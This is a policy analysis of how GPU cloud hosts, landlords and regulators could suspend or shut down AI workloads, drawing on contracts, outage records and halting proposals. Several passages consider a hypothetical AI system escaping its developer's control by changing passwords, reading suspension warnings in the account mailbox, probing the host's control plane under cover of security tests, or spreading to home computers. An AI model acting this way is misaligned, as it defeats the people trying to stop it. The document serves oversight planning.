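NVIDIA rents out computing under its own Cloud Agreement (NVIDIA, 2025), which lets it suspend or restrict access at any time for any reason that could lead to termination, including material breach and the need to comply with the law. It may notify the customer afterwards. A customer has 30 days to cure a breach before termination, or five days if it owes money, but neither period delays a suspension. NVIDIA also doesn't keep a customer's data for it to retrieve afterwards.

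One of NVIDIA's more unusual grounds lets it act if the customer joins a lawsuit against it over the cloud service. Parler and Rhodium both went to court to get their service back, and under this agreement doing so would give the host another reason to keep the service off. A judge might well refuse to enforce the clause that way, but it would still make customers hesitate to sue.

NVIDIA may also act where necessary to comply with its "service provider agreements". If NVIDIA rents capacity from another cloud and that cloud objects to what a customer is doing, NVIDIA can stop the customer. For customers who buy through a reseller, NVIDIA may suspend service if the reseller pays late.

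The agreement forbids malware and attacks on any network or system, so NVIDIA could stop the hospital attack at once. Stopping a legal training run would be harder, unless the customer was using the service to develop something that competes with NVIDIA, which the agreement also forbids.

Terms this loose are common among GPU hosts. Together AI, which rents out GPU clusters and runs models for customers, may suspend an account at any time, with or without cause or notice, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination*. CUDO Compute, a smaller host, has slightly narrower terms, which let it restrict or suspend access where reasonably necessary to protect its customers or infrastructure, or to meet its legal obligations. The terms don't mention protecting the public, so CUDO would have to rely on its legal obligations to stop an attack on an outside hospital.

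Customers can also buy capacity that carries almost no protection. Under CoreWeave's *Spot Services Terms*, customers rent machines on demand, and CoreWeave may take the machines back without finding a violation, through a process it can change at any time.

### Marketplaces

Some companies sell GPU time on machines they don't own. On SF Compute, a marketplace based in San Francisco, both buyers and sellers can list offers. Each offer specifies the price, start time, number of servers, duration, region and type of machine. TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) describes its service as an "online sales platform".

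Where an outside seller owns the machines, the marketplace and the seller share the power to stop a customer's work. The marketplace controls the customer's account and can refuse new orders, but it can shut down machines already in use only if its own software manages them or the seller cooperates. The seller, or the data centre that houses the machines, can cut their power and network. However, the seller may know nothing about the customer, who can rent machines from another seller a few minutes after being cut off. Only the marketplace can see everything that one customer has rented.

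How much this matters depends on the job. For a large training run, a buyer would normally rent the example cluster's 128 servers from one seller in one building, and one phone call to that seller could stop the run. Copies of a finished model could instead be running on eight machines from each of sixteen sellers in several countries, so the marketplace would have to disable the account and then make sure that all sixteen sellers had stopped the copies.

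Fixed rental periods help a little, but they can be too slow in an emergency. A customer that has bought two weeks of computing keeps the machines until the two weeks end, then loses them unless it buys more, even if neither company does anything.

### When Lambda's controls failed

The tools a cloud provider uses to halt machines depend on its control plane, and Lambda's control plane failed several times in 2026. *Launches Failing in Multiple Regions* (2026), on Lambda's status page, describes the March failure. Two services that copy such notices recorded the other failures, Pingoru in *Launches Disabled in Multiple Regions* (2026) and *Launches and Terminations Failing in Multiple Regions* (2026), and IsDown in *US-SOUTH-3 Instance Launch / Termination Issues* (2026).

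| Date in 2026 | What failed | Regions | Duration | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Launching and terminating machines | Six | Not given | None |
| 2 to 5 March | Launching machines | One, then ten | About 67 hours | Fault in creating firewall rulesets |
| 20 May | Launching and terminating machines | Ten | About 3 hours 20 minutes | None, though Lambda had found it within 20 minutes |
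| 4 June | Launching and terminating machines | One | About 2 hours | None |

In May, Lambda itself disabled launches and terminations in the ten regions after a problem with its customer dashboard. It asked anyone who had tried to terminate a machine during the incident to open a support ticket. A customer who wanted to shut down a misbehaving AI system that night couldn't rely on the usual terminate button, but could still log in and shut down the operating system, unless the AI system had changed the passwords.

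Lambda has not published a cause, so people outside the company can't tell from the notices whether its own staff could still stop a machine. They may have been able to, since engineers can often send commands directly to the virtualization software or the management controller without going through the system that customers use. But Lambda may also have disabled terminations because its internal tools were unreliable at the time.

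The March failure is more worrying for a host that wants to isolate a customer. Machines failed to launch for customers who needed a new firewall ruleset, the list of what traffic may reach a machine. If Lambda's staff used the same system to block a suspect's traffic, their new rules might have failed too. Lambda was working on the fault with an unnamed "service provider", so it apparently depended on another company to repair part of its own cloud.

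Such failures would rarely coincide with an emergency by chance. The May and June incidents together lasted about five and a half hours, less than 0.4% of those two months, and the second affected a single region. But an emergency might itself cause the failure. An AI system that launched thousands of machines with stolen credentials could overload the control plane, and an intruder who got into the control plane could disable terminations. In either case, the host would need a way to power off servers without using the control plane.

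### Neoclouds compared with hyperscalers

Some evidence suggests that hyperscalers, which have larger staffs and older systems, are better at stopping customers. But much of the comparison is guesswork because hosts rarely publish how their abuse teams work.

Lambda promises to monitor its managed clusters around the clock, but its staff are in the data centres only eight hours a day, five days a week, with others on call. If the remote controls failed on a Friday evening, Lambda would have to send someone to the site or ask the building owner's technicians for help. Hyperscalers generally keep staff at their big campuses day and night, although those staff might not be able to find and switch off the right customer's machines quickly.

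Lambda monitors its clusters for faults around the clock, and CoreWeave's repair automation checks for hardware faults, but neither is evidence of a team that watches for abuse at all hours. AWS has automated tools that quarantine leaked keys, and Google runs automated abuse detection on its AI services. Neoclouds would probably notice an attack more slowly than hyperscalers, but this is a guess.

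Suspension can be delayed even at hyperscalers. Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* warns that machines may keep running for a time after Google suspends a billing account. Under its service terms, AWS normally gives a customer two business days to remove prohibited content before it disables access or suspends the service, with exceptions such as illegal content. CoreWeave's acceptable use policy contains no such delay.

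Neoclouds also have fewer sites. Lambda's incident notices name at least eleven regions, whereas each of the big three hyperscalers has dozens. A customer at a small host therefore has fewer places to restart a job after the host stops it in one region. But a neocloud that rents space in many buildings from different landlords may have trouble getting physical help at some of them.

Neoclouds probably know their large customers better than those who rent by the hour. Lambda has to approve each cluster reservation, a delay that SemiAnalysis complains about. Lambda could use this step to ask what the cluster is for, but it doesn't disclose whether it does. For hourly customers, Lambda screens payments, which catches stolen cards more reliably than dangerous projects. It accepts only major credit cards from listed countries and treats a purchase made through a VPN, which hides the buyer's location,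 as suspicious.

NVIDIA's agreement allows its cloud service to collect more technical information, including usage data, logs and lists of installed applications, for purposes such as running and improving the service. Those lists could show whether a customer is running a training cluster or a chatbot service.

Lambda's business is also moving towards fewer and larger customers. Sacra's *Lambda prioritizes multi-year training contracts*, a summary for investors, reports that Lambda closed its chat assistant and its service for running models to concentrate its GPUs on several-year training contracts. Engineers who spend years keeping one customer's training cluster running will probably know what the customer is building and how much of their employer's revenue depends on it.

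## Stacked hosts and the contracts of the largest AI customers, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the hyperscalers were short of GPUs, and some began renting them from neoclouds. Microsoft's agreement with CoreWeave dates from February 2023, according to Lockwood's online notes on the company. Fortune (2025), citing CoreWeave's stock-market filing, reported that Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue and one unnamed customer for another 15%. Sacra's *Microsoft buys GPUs from CoreWeave* says that Microsoft needed the capacity partly to keep ChatGPT running. The page looks machine-written, but the claim is plausible, since OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud at the time.

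CoreWeave rents many of its buildings. One cluster can therefore have a landlord, a neocloud that owns the servers, a hyperscaler that manages the account and an AI laboratory that runs the software. Each company normally has contracts only with those next to it in the chain.

### A building in North Dakota

Applied Digital, a data-centre developer, leases data centres in Ellendale, North Dakota, to CoreWeave. Applied Digital's *Datacenter Lease Building 2* (2025) names a subsidiary, APLD ELN-02 LLC, as landlord of a 100 MW building. CoreWeave also rents a 150 MW building on the same site.

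Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) explains that the two companies reworked the leases for these two buildings in March 2026, while CoreWeave was refinancing some of its debt. CoreWeave moved the lease obligations for some halls to a subsidiary and provided a $50 million letter of credit, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade*. For the larger building, CoreWeave's *Unconditional Springing Guaranty of Payment and Performance* (2026) backs the lease with the parent company's credit. A springing guaranty takes effect only if certain events occur. The arrangement therefore involves four legal entities even before counting CoreWeave's customers, and a caller who wanted the power cut might first have to find out which of the four could agree to it.

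Suppose the example cluster of 1,024 GPUs were one of about 75 clusters of that size in the 100 MW building. Suppose also that CoreWeave rented the cluster to Microsoft, which rented it to an AI laboratory. Public sources document each of these links, but their combination in Ellendale is hypothetical.

| Company | What it can switch off | What it knows about the workload | What else might stop |
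|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Breakers, cross-connects, entry to the building | Power draw | Other CoreWeave customers on the same supply |
| Neocloud | Each server and its network connection | Which servers are busy, and which customer rents them | Little, if it knows the right servers |
| Hyperscaler | The laboratory's account, machines and credentials | The laboratory's name, bills and usage | The laboratory's other projects |
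| AI laboratory | The program itself | What the model is for and what it has been doing | Nothing |

If a program on the cluster attacked a hospital, the hospital's staff would see an internet address that probably belonged to Microsoft or CoreWeave. Microsoft could look up the account and suspend it within minutes. CoreWeave would know that the servers were Microsoft's but perhaps not which Microsoft customer was using them. The landlord would see the building drawing its usual amount of power and couldn't find the 32 racks without asking CoreWeave.

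The neocloud's tools in the table depend on it keeping the passwords to the management controllers. A hyperscaler that rents thousands of whole servers may want to run those controllers with its own software. If it does, the neocloud would be in much the same position as a colocation host, relying on breakers, cables and any switches it still manages.

Some chains are shorter. IREN, a former bitcoin miner, is to supply Microsoft with NVIDIA GPUs in four data centres at its site in Childress, Texas, which together provide about 200 MW for computing. TechInformed reports that IREN is buying the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion. IREN therefore controls both the breakers and the servers, with no separate landlord. The chain continues to Microsoft's own customers. W.Media's *Neocloud provider Iren secures US$9.7bn AI cloud deal with Microsoft* quotes a Microsoft executive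 describing the infrastructure as being "for our customers".

Small clusters can have longer chains of providers. QumulusAI, which keeps its GPUs partly in its own buildings and partly in colocation space, deployed two clusters totalling 680 GPUs with Shadeform, a platform that resells computing from more than 30 clouds. The users were companies that run AI models for other companies. If one of those models misbehaved in a colocated cluster, its developer, the company running it, Shadeform, QumulusAI and the landlord could each try to stop it, but none of them would have complete information.

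### What a landlord may do to a neocloud

A neocloud's landlord often has more freedom to cut power than the neocloud has to suspend its own customers. One example is the contract between H5 Data Centers, a colocation company, and The Cloud Minders, a GPU cloud company. It resembles Centersquare's, and H5 Data Centers' *Master Services Agreement* (2024) gives H5 several grounds for suspension.

- For an unpaid bill, H5 may suspend all services, including entry to the building, after five business days' notice. The Cloud Minders has 30 days to pay most invoices, so this can happen about 37 days after the invoice date.
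- If a breach is interfering with or damaging H5's property, H5 may suspend at once, and may terminate if The Cloud Minders hasn't fixed the problem within 24 hours of notice.
- If The Cloud Minders breaks one of H5's policies, including its acceptable use policy, H5 may suspend its access to the service. This clause has no cure period.
- H5 may also suspend service, on notice, where it reasonably determines that a law or regulation requires it.

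Other material breaches carry a 30-day cure period before termination. H5's power to respond to the hospital attack would therefore depend mostly on the acceptable use policy. If that policy bans hacking, as such policies usually do, H5 could act at once, even if neither company had written the program. The contract defines the customer's data to include code that the customer's own clients store or transmit.

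H5 would have more trouble finding out who those clients are. It can demand a list of The Cloud Minders' clients "with equipment collocated" in the space, but somebody who rents a GPU server by the hour owns no equipment there, so this clause probably doesn't cover them. H5 would have to ask The Cloud Minders to identify them voluntarily, or cut off the whole neocloud.

An AI developer that has paid its own bills can also lose its servers because the neocloud hasn't paid its landlord. H5's contract with The Cloud Minders gives the neocloud's clients no service credits, and The Cloud Minders must cover H5's costs if those clients sue. The contract also states that H5's affiliate may be leasing the building from another company. If the affiliate lost that lease, The Cloud Minders could lose its rights too.

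The contract states that it is not a lease and gives The Cloud Minders only a "revocable license" to use the space. CoreWeave's position in Ellendale is stronger because it has a lease. In much of the United States, a landlord has to go to court to remove a tenant, although commercial leases can alter the rules. A landlord that cut the power to force a tenant out would risk an injunction like the one Rhodium won against Whinstone.

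The Ellendale lease also excludes CoreWeave's competitors from its definition of an "Acceptable Counterparty", presumably to stop a rival from gaining control of the power by buying the building or otherwise taking the landlord's place.

### CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI

CoreWeave and OpenAI's *Master Services Agreement – Bare Metal Environment* (2025), signed on 7 and 8 May, removes nearly every suspension right in CoreWeave's standard terms. The public copy, which CoreWeave filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, omits prices and many deadlines. The agreement may not cover all of CoreWeave's services to OpenAI, since the companies had signed another master agreement in March.

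Section 2(d) bars CoreWeave from cutting OpenAI off for any reason, with a few exceptions. These are the exceptions in section 2(d) itself, non-payment under section 11(a), and suspension that OpenAI requests under the security standards.

| Ground for suspension | Condition |
|---|---|
| Law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction | It must expressly require CoreWeave to suspend |
| Demand from a regulator | It must legally bind CoreWeave and come from an agency that oversees CoreWeave or its affiliates |
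| Planned outage | Both companies must have agreed to it |
| Force majeure, meaning an outside event such as a war or a natural disaster | CoreWeave must be unable to work around it |
| Non-payment | OpenAI must have received notice and still not paid after a cure period; sums it disputes in good faith don't count |
| OpenAI's own request | The security standards set the procedure |

None of these covers an attack on a hospital. A phone call from the FBI wouldn't be enough without an order, and neither would a binding demand from an agency that regulates OpenAI but not CoreWeave. It isn't obvious which agencies, if any, oversee a GPU cloud. The word "injunction" is more promising, because the hospital itself could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order directing CoreWeave to stop the machines. Judges sometimes grant these within a day.

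Unless the law forbids it, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI as soon as it learns of a cause for suspension, including an order, share the information it has, and help OpenAI challenge a court order or subpoena if OpenAI wants to. The suspension must be as short as possible. The agreement lets CoreWeave send notices to the email address on the account, so an AI system that could read that mailbox might see the warning when staff do.

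CoreWeave might try to treat an AI system's escape from OpenAI's control as force majeure. The definition ends with "any other similar unforeseeable event", and such an escape would be beyond CoreWeave's control. But its examples, such as wars, pandemics and power failures, prevent a company from performing, and a misbehaving customer doesn't prevent CoreWeave from running servers. AI developers have also warned about loss of control for years, so a court might not find it unforeseeable. The definition also lists government "actions or restrictions". An informal request might count as an action, but CoreWeave could avoid its effect by declining.

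#### Unlawful use

Section 9(c) also bars CoreWeave from terminating the agreement if OpenAI or its users break the law or the acceptable use policy. CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is indemnification, meaning that OpenAI covers the cost of third-party claims against CoreWeave. If the hospital sued CoreWeave, OpenAI would pay, but CoreWeave would have to leave the cluster running.

Section 3(a) lists the documents whose material violation counts as a material breach of the agreement, and the acceptable use policy isn't among them. In section 3(b), OpenAI promises only to make commercially reasonable efforts, within a commercially reasonable time, to cut off a user who breaks the rules.

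The agreement's exhibits override its main text where they conflict, and the acceptable use policy is Exhibit B. If Exhibit B has the same wording as CoreWeave's published policy, which allows suspension at CoreWeave's good-faith discretion, CoreWeave could argue that it overrides the ban in section 2(d). OpenAI would answer that section 9(c) applies "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary", and the agreement includes its exhibits. OpenAI has the better argument, but the individual order forms rank above everything else, and one of them could contain different rules.

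OpenAI takes on a serious risk in return. The agreement caps what either company can owe the other, but the cap doesn't apply to OpenAI's duty to indemnify CoreWeave for unlawful use. If a program on CoreWeave's servers caused a billion dollars of damage and the victims sued CoreWeave, OpenAI could owe all of it. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to stop the program itself, as long as it knows about the problem and still controls the servers.

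#### What CoreWeave may look at

CoreWeave may look at OpenAI's data only when the law or a legally binding demand requires it, and only on a lawyer's advice and after giving OpenAI written notice. Under Section 4(d), CoreWeave also has "no obligation (or right)" to assess the data for legal problems. CoreWeave's standard terms allow it to read far more of a customer's data.

It may still collect performance statistics, including how heavily OpenAI uses the servers, if they don't reveal OpenAI's data. It must also monitor its own systems for break-ins.

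Even a break-in by OpenAI's software would be hard for CoreWeave to interpret, because section 4(b) covers tests in which OpenAI tries to get past CoreWeave's security. OpenAI must hand over the results, but the section doesn't require it to warn CoreWeave in advance. If an AI system on the cluster started probing CoreWeave's control plane, CoreWeave's engineers might reasonably assume that OpenAI's security team was running a test.

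If CoreWeave concluded that the incident wasn't a test, it could rely on section 4(h), which requires it to take "all appropriate steps" to minimise harm after a security incident, in consultation with OpenAI. That would cover changing its own passwords and repairing its own software, but probably not cutting off OpenAI's servers, because section 4(h) isn't among the exceptions to the ban on suspension.

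CoreWeave's duty of confidentiality also makes it harder to call for help. The duty covers information that CoreWeave learns through "inspection or observation", and the liability cap doesn't apply to breaches, so an engineer who volunteered something alarming they had noticed to the police could expose the company to a large claim. Courts are reluctant to enforce a confidentiality promise against somebody reporting a crime, but a lawyer would still want to consider the risk before anyone called, which would delay the decision.

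#### After termination

CoreWeave can still terminate the agreement if OpenAI doesn't pay, becomes insolvent or commits another material breach. OpenAI first gets a cure period, which the agreement extends for breaches other than non-payment while OpenAI is using its best efforts to fix them.

Even after termination, Section 10 requires CoreWeave to keep providing the service during a "termination period", which OpenAI pays for. CoreWeave has to announce the end date at least two weeks ahead, and the period has a minimum length that only OpenAI can shorten. The public version of the contract omits that minimum and the condition that applies if OpenAI hasn't paid. This is sensible protection for a company whose products would fail if a thousand servers disappeared overnight, but it means that CoreWeave can't use termination, the strongest step the contract allows, to shut the servers off quickly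 in an emergency.

### CoreWeave's agreement with Meta

Meta signed with CoreWeave in December 2023, and the contract became public in 2025. The *Master Services Agreement* (2023) is much closer to CoreWeave's standard terms.

| Question | Agreement with OpenAI | Agreement with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| May CoreWeave suspend to protect its own systems? | No | Yes, in its "sole discretion" |
| May it suspend for emergency maintenance? | No; critical maintenance needs at least 24 hours' notice | Yes, in its "sole discretion" |
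| Is a breach of the acceptable use policy a breach of contract? | It leads only to indemnification | Yes |
| May it suspend for non-payment? | After notice and a cure period | At any time, even for outdated payment details |
| May it assess the customer's data for legal problems? | "No obligation (or right)" | No obligation |
| Does service continue after termination? | Yes, for a fixed period | The contract doesn't require it |

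CoreWeave may temporarily limit or suspend Meta's use of its services without owing Meta anything if it does so to maintain the "security or integrity" of its own or its suppliers' network and hardware. If Meta's software attacked CoreWeave's control plane, CoreWeave could cut it off immediately. CoreWeave might also be able to suspend Meta's use to protect the landlord's cooling system, since the landlord is arguably one of CoreWeave's suppliers.

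The clause fits the hospital attack less well, because a hospital is neither CoreWeave nor a supplier. CoreWeave could argue that the attack threatened its network, for example because other networks might block its addresses in response. New York law governs the agreement and normally bars a company from using contractual discretion arbitrarily or irrationally. Stopping an attack would meet that standard even if the argument about the threat to CoreWeave's network was slightly strained.

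CoreWeave could also make a simpler argument from its acceptable use policy, which is part of the Meta contract. Nothing in that contract's main text cancels the right to suspend under the policy, but section 9(c) of the OpenAI contract does. CoreWeave could therefore probably stop the same program for Meta but not for OpenAI.

Termination is still slow, because CoreWeave must first give Meta written notice and a cure period. CoreWeave redacted the length of that period from the public contract. But if CoreWeave terminates over a breach, Meta owes the remaining fees on every order, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the servers or renting them to others. Termination therefore costs CoreWeave much less, and is a far greater threat to Meta, than it would be without this clause.

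Meta's contract keeps the rule on payment details from the standard terms, so CoreWeave could in principle cut off Meta's access to its servers if Meta failed to update its billing information. CoreWeave would not do that to one of the richest companies in the world, but the contract allows it. By contrast, CoreWeave is not allowed to stop OpenAI from attacking a hospital.

The difference probably reflects bargaining power and timing. CoreWeave was still a small company in 2023, and Meta seems to have accepted most of CoreWeave's standard contract. By May 2025 OpenAI was buying enough to rewrite the terms, and it had presumably thought harder about losing its servers. As with OpenAI, later order forms take precedence over the main agreement and may have changed Meta's terms.

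### Microsoft as the customer

Microsoft limits its own right to suspend customers, but it also rents GPUs from other providers and could lose service itself. In September 2025 it agreed to rent dedicated GPU capacity for five years from Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, at a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025) puts the contract's value at about $17.4 billion, or $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes additional capacity.

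Microsoft or Nebius may terminate the contract if the other commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it within 60 days. Microsoft may also drop part of the capacity if Nebius delivers it late and can't offer a substitute. Nebius' summary of the contract mentions no right to suspend service, but a summary could easily omit one. If Nebius had no such right and Microsoft ignored a complaint about the hospital attack, Nebius would have to wait 60 days before it could lawfully end the service.

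Microsoft's advance payments give it further protection against wrongful suspension. Nebius later disclosed that Microsoft would pay nearly $7 billion upfront, and that the total is due however much of the capacity Microsoft uses, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). That is about 40% of the contract's value. IREN's contract, worth about $9.7 billion, provides a smaller advance of 20% for each instalment of capacity. A host that has spent such an advance on GPUs can't easily repay it if the customer leaves because of a wrongful suspension.

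Microsoft pays for the capacity whether it uses it or not, so Nebius loses nothing if Microsoft itself stops a customer's program. The quickest route for a worried host with this kind of contract is therefore to persuade the hyperscaler to act, because the hyperscaler usually has clearer rights over its own customers and can stop a program more precisely. But the hyperscaler will have to make the same kind of judgement that took Microsoft 50 days in the case of the Israeli unit.

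### Would a host break its contract?

CoreWeave's engineers can switch off a server even if the contract forbids suspension. The contract only determines what CoreWeave owes afterwards. Whether a host would break such a contract in a real emergency depends on how much it would owe, the evidence it had, and how long it would have to keep the customer off.

The first reason to expect hosts to obey the contract is financial. The Nebius contract is worth about $9.5 million a day to the host and the IREN contract about $5.3 million. In all of 2024 CoreWeave's revenue averaged about $5.2 million a day, more than three-fifths of it from Microsoft. Losing a customer of that size could ruin a neocloud. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had walked away from some CoreWeave agreements over missed deadlines, which CoreWeave denied (the report is summarised in Capital Brief's *Microsoft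 withdraws some CoreWeave agreements ahead of US$35b IPO*).

The possible damages are also larger than in an ordinary hosting dispute. Under the OpenAI agreement, neither the liability cap nor the exclusion of lost revenue applies to "willful misconduct". OpenAI would argue that deliberately shutting down servers when the contract forbids it is willful misconduct. If the servers were running ChatGPT, the lost revenue could be many times the rent.

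Lenders add to the pressure not to suspend large customers. Neoclouds borrow to buy GPUs and promise the lenders the income from particular customer contracts. Nebius planned to borrow against its Microsoft contract, and CoreWeave has loans that depend on an OpenAI contract. If CoreWeave stopped the servers and OpenAI stopped paying, a CoreWeave subsidiary might miss a loan payment, and the lenders could step in. CoreWeave's landlord in Ellendale has its own lenders, who count on CoreWeave's rent. An executive deciding whether to cut off a customer would know that the decision could affect several other companies' finances.

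There is a reasonable case on the other side, mainly because a suspension can be short. Under the OpenAI agreement, a party may terminate for a material breach only if the other fails to fix it within the cure period. If CoreWeave isolated the servers for six hours and then restored them, it would have cured the breach, and OpenAI probably couldn't terminate. The Nebius contract has a cure period of 60 days. OpenAI could still sue for its losses, but six hours' rent on the example cluster is only about $12,000.

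New York's courts have also read "wilful" narrowly in this setting. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software company had deliberately abandoned a contract that excluded "willful acts" from its liability cap. The state's highest court kept the cap in place, holding that the words meant truly culpable, harmful conduct and didn't cover deliberate non-performance out of economic self-interest. A host that stopped an attack on a hospital would have a far more sympathetic motive. OpenAI could point out that its contract is worded slightly differently and that CoreWeave knew the shutdown would hurt it, but I expect most judges would side with the host if the attack was real.

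The defence of necessity would be of little help to CoreWeave. New York's criminal law excuses some emergency acts that prevent a greater harm, but switching off one's own servers isn't normally a crime. CoreWeave would instead need a defence to a claim for breach of contract, and contract law has no general rule of necessity. The nearest equivalent is public policy, under which courts refuse to enforce a promise if doing so would help somebody commit a crime. CoreWeave also promises in the OpenAI agreement to comply with all applicable laws. If it knew about the attack and keeping the servers on made it an accomplice, that promise would conflict with the ban on suspension. But supplying an ordinary service to a wrongdoer usually doesn't make a company an accomplice, so this argument would work only in an extreme case.

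NVIDIA has agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). This could replace some of CoreWeave's income if a big customer left for good. It wouldn't help much during a suspension, because CoreWeave would have to keep the servers ready for the customer's return.

A host that decided to breach could keep the damage small. CoreWeave could use the DPUs to block traffic from the example cluster to the hospital's addresses and leave everything else running. This might still break the agreement, which also restricts changes that reduce what the service can do, but OpenAI would have great difficulty proving a loss. The block would fail if the program switched to another target, and CoreWeave would then have to decide whether to cut off the internet connection altogether.

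CoreWeave also has a financial reason to get an order from a court or regulator before suspending service. When it suspends service under section 2(d), OpenAI normally stops paying for the time lost. But if a court or regulator requires the suspension solely because OpenAI broke the agreement, OpenAI has to keep paying. A cautious host would therefore isolate as little as possible, phone OpenAI to ask it to formally request a suspension, and have its lawyers seek a court order in the meantime.

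A host would probably suspend a customer for a few hours to stop a visible attack, even if that breached the contract. The evidence would be in the traffic, the customer would get little sympathy in court, and letting the attack continue could lose the host more business than stopping it. A dangerous training run is different because the host may not look at the data, so it would be relying on outside experts whom the customer disputes. The suspension would also have to last weeks or months to achieve anything, which is probably longer than the contract's cure period. OpenAI could then terminate, sue for the loss of a model that was very expensive to train, and move to a competitor. A neocloud that depends on one or two customers is unlikely to accept that unless an order compels it.

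## Who can order a host to stop: proposals, laws and incidents, 2023 to 2026

An order from a court or regulator would solve most of the problems a host has with a customer like OpenAI. But researchers and governments disagree about who should have the legal power to give that order, and about whether hosts are the right companies to receive it.

### The case for making hosts enforce the rules

Heim and colleagues want hosts to help AI regulators roughly as banks help governments catch money launderers. Banks have to check who their customers are, keep records, ask about suspicious payments and refuse some of them. Hosts could do the same for customers who buy large amounts of computing. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model and few hosts can supply them, so a regulator could reach most frontier developers through a handful of hosts without affecting other customers.

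If a law required developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, a host could ask for proof of notification before handing over the GPUs, then compare the cluster's actual use with what the customer had declared. If the two didn't match, the host could ask for an explanation, reduce the customer's GPUs, stop the job, or cut the customer off and report it. This would make alarming but legal training runs easier to handle, because the host would only have to check that the customer had the right paperwork, not judge whether the model was dangerous.

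A developer might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its training run among several hosts. Heim and colleagues answer that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold sits just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten hosts to keep each host's share below it, and training across that many sites is slow and hard to hide.

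That answer was stronger in 2024 than it is now. More companies rent out large GPU clusters, and better training methods let a developer get a similar model with less computing, so the developer may not need to cross the threshold. Heim and colleagues expected training methods to improve in this way and wanted regulators to keep revising the threshold.

Heim and colleagues' scheme fits cloud hosting best. They cover bare metal briefly, mostly in appendices, and don't discuss colocation. By their definition, a compute provider makes computing available. A colocation host doesn't do this, so a laboratory that puts its own servers in an Equinix building would count as its own provider. They trust that arrangement least, because a company that checks itself can gain from reporting falsely. For such cases, they suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

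A regulator could also ask the colocation landlord for power readings, since the landlord often meters the power. If a customer claims that its cage holds office servers but the cage draws a steady 1.3 MW, like the example cluster, the customer would need to explain the discrepancy.

The scheme also has only one host between the developer and the government. In a chain of companies like the one in Ellendale, a law would have to specify which company keeps the records and which one acts on an order, because otherwise each could reasonably leave those duties to another.

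### The case for tracking chips and registering sites

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments need to be able to halt dangerous AI work everywhere at once. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Hosts can't deliver a worldwide halt on their own, because some laboratories own their buildings and have no outside host, and a customer that one host cuts off can move to a host in another country.

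Barnett and colleagues propose that authorities track AI chips from the factory onwards and gather them in a small number of registered data centres. Inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras would monitor these sites, where authorities could shut off the chips. Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each measure is. "High" means no technical hurdle remains, and "low" means nobody has a working prototype or important details are still undefined.

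| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High |
| Inspecting data centres, or monitoring them continuously | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches for chips or limits on the links between them | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Location checks or usage controls built into the chips | Low |
| Monitoring the work through software | Low |

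These ratings are preliminary, but the controls inside chips are rated least ready, and those rated ready depend on buildings that hosts already run. Shutting down a registered colocation hall might require only its breaker panel and a government inspector on site. Heim and colleagues would leave control of the panel to the host, with instructions on when to act, while Barnett and colleagues want the government to oversee the site directly.

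Barnett and colleagues' plan covers colocation without any special provision, because it tracks hardware regardless of who rents what to whom. If a customer bought the example cluster and installed it in a rented cage, the authorities would know about the 128 servers from the sale and about the building from the register. They might still ignore a cluster this small, since the plan leaves the minimum size for monitoring to be decided. A site that size matters more once a dangerous model exists, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one.

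Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI system in an emergency is fairly simple as long as it stays in data centres. Finding it may be harder. Authorities could trace its internet address, but that might fail if many copies were running on home computers. They list cutting parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons as possible last resorts, and say it is unclear whether anything would work by then. This is a good reason to stop a system before it spreads, and a host can do that far sooner than an international inspection agency, because no such agency exists yet.

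The plan also needs political support that is hard to find. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called the draft preliminary. The rule covered only sales, but a permit for every export would have given the US government much of the record that chip tracking requires.

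Critics can also object that a switch that stops every large cluster in a country would be a tempting target for hackers, and that an official could use it by mistake, as Google apparently did on a smaller scale with Railway. Barnett and colleagues admit that their measures would greatly expand international government authority, but they argue that regulating dangerous AI after somebody has built it would require far more intrusive measures and might not work.

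The two proposals suit different emergencies. If the example cluster is attacking a hospital, the host can act within minutes, and this doesn't require a register of the world's chips. Suspending individual customers won't be enough for governments to enforce a five-year ban on a kind of training, because a determined developer can buy its own servers and run them in a warehouse.

### The fear of a foreign shut-off

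Most of the big cloud companies are American, so a law that let Washington order them to suspend a customer would affect companies and governments worldwide. Indian companies can already see the risk, because Microsoft cut off Nayara over European sanctions. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026), the United States increasingly used export controls as a tool of foreign policy in that period, though their main purpose had been national security. Foreign customers might expect it to use a power to halt dangerous AI in the same way.

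Heim and colleagues take the distrust seriously. They note that a 2017 Chinese law requires the country's companies to help its intelligence services when told to, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They expect oversight rules of this kind to cost American hosts some foreign business. Several governments, including those of India, Japan and the UK, were already looking for ways to build their own computing capacity.

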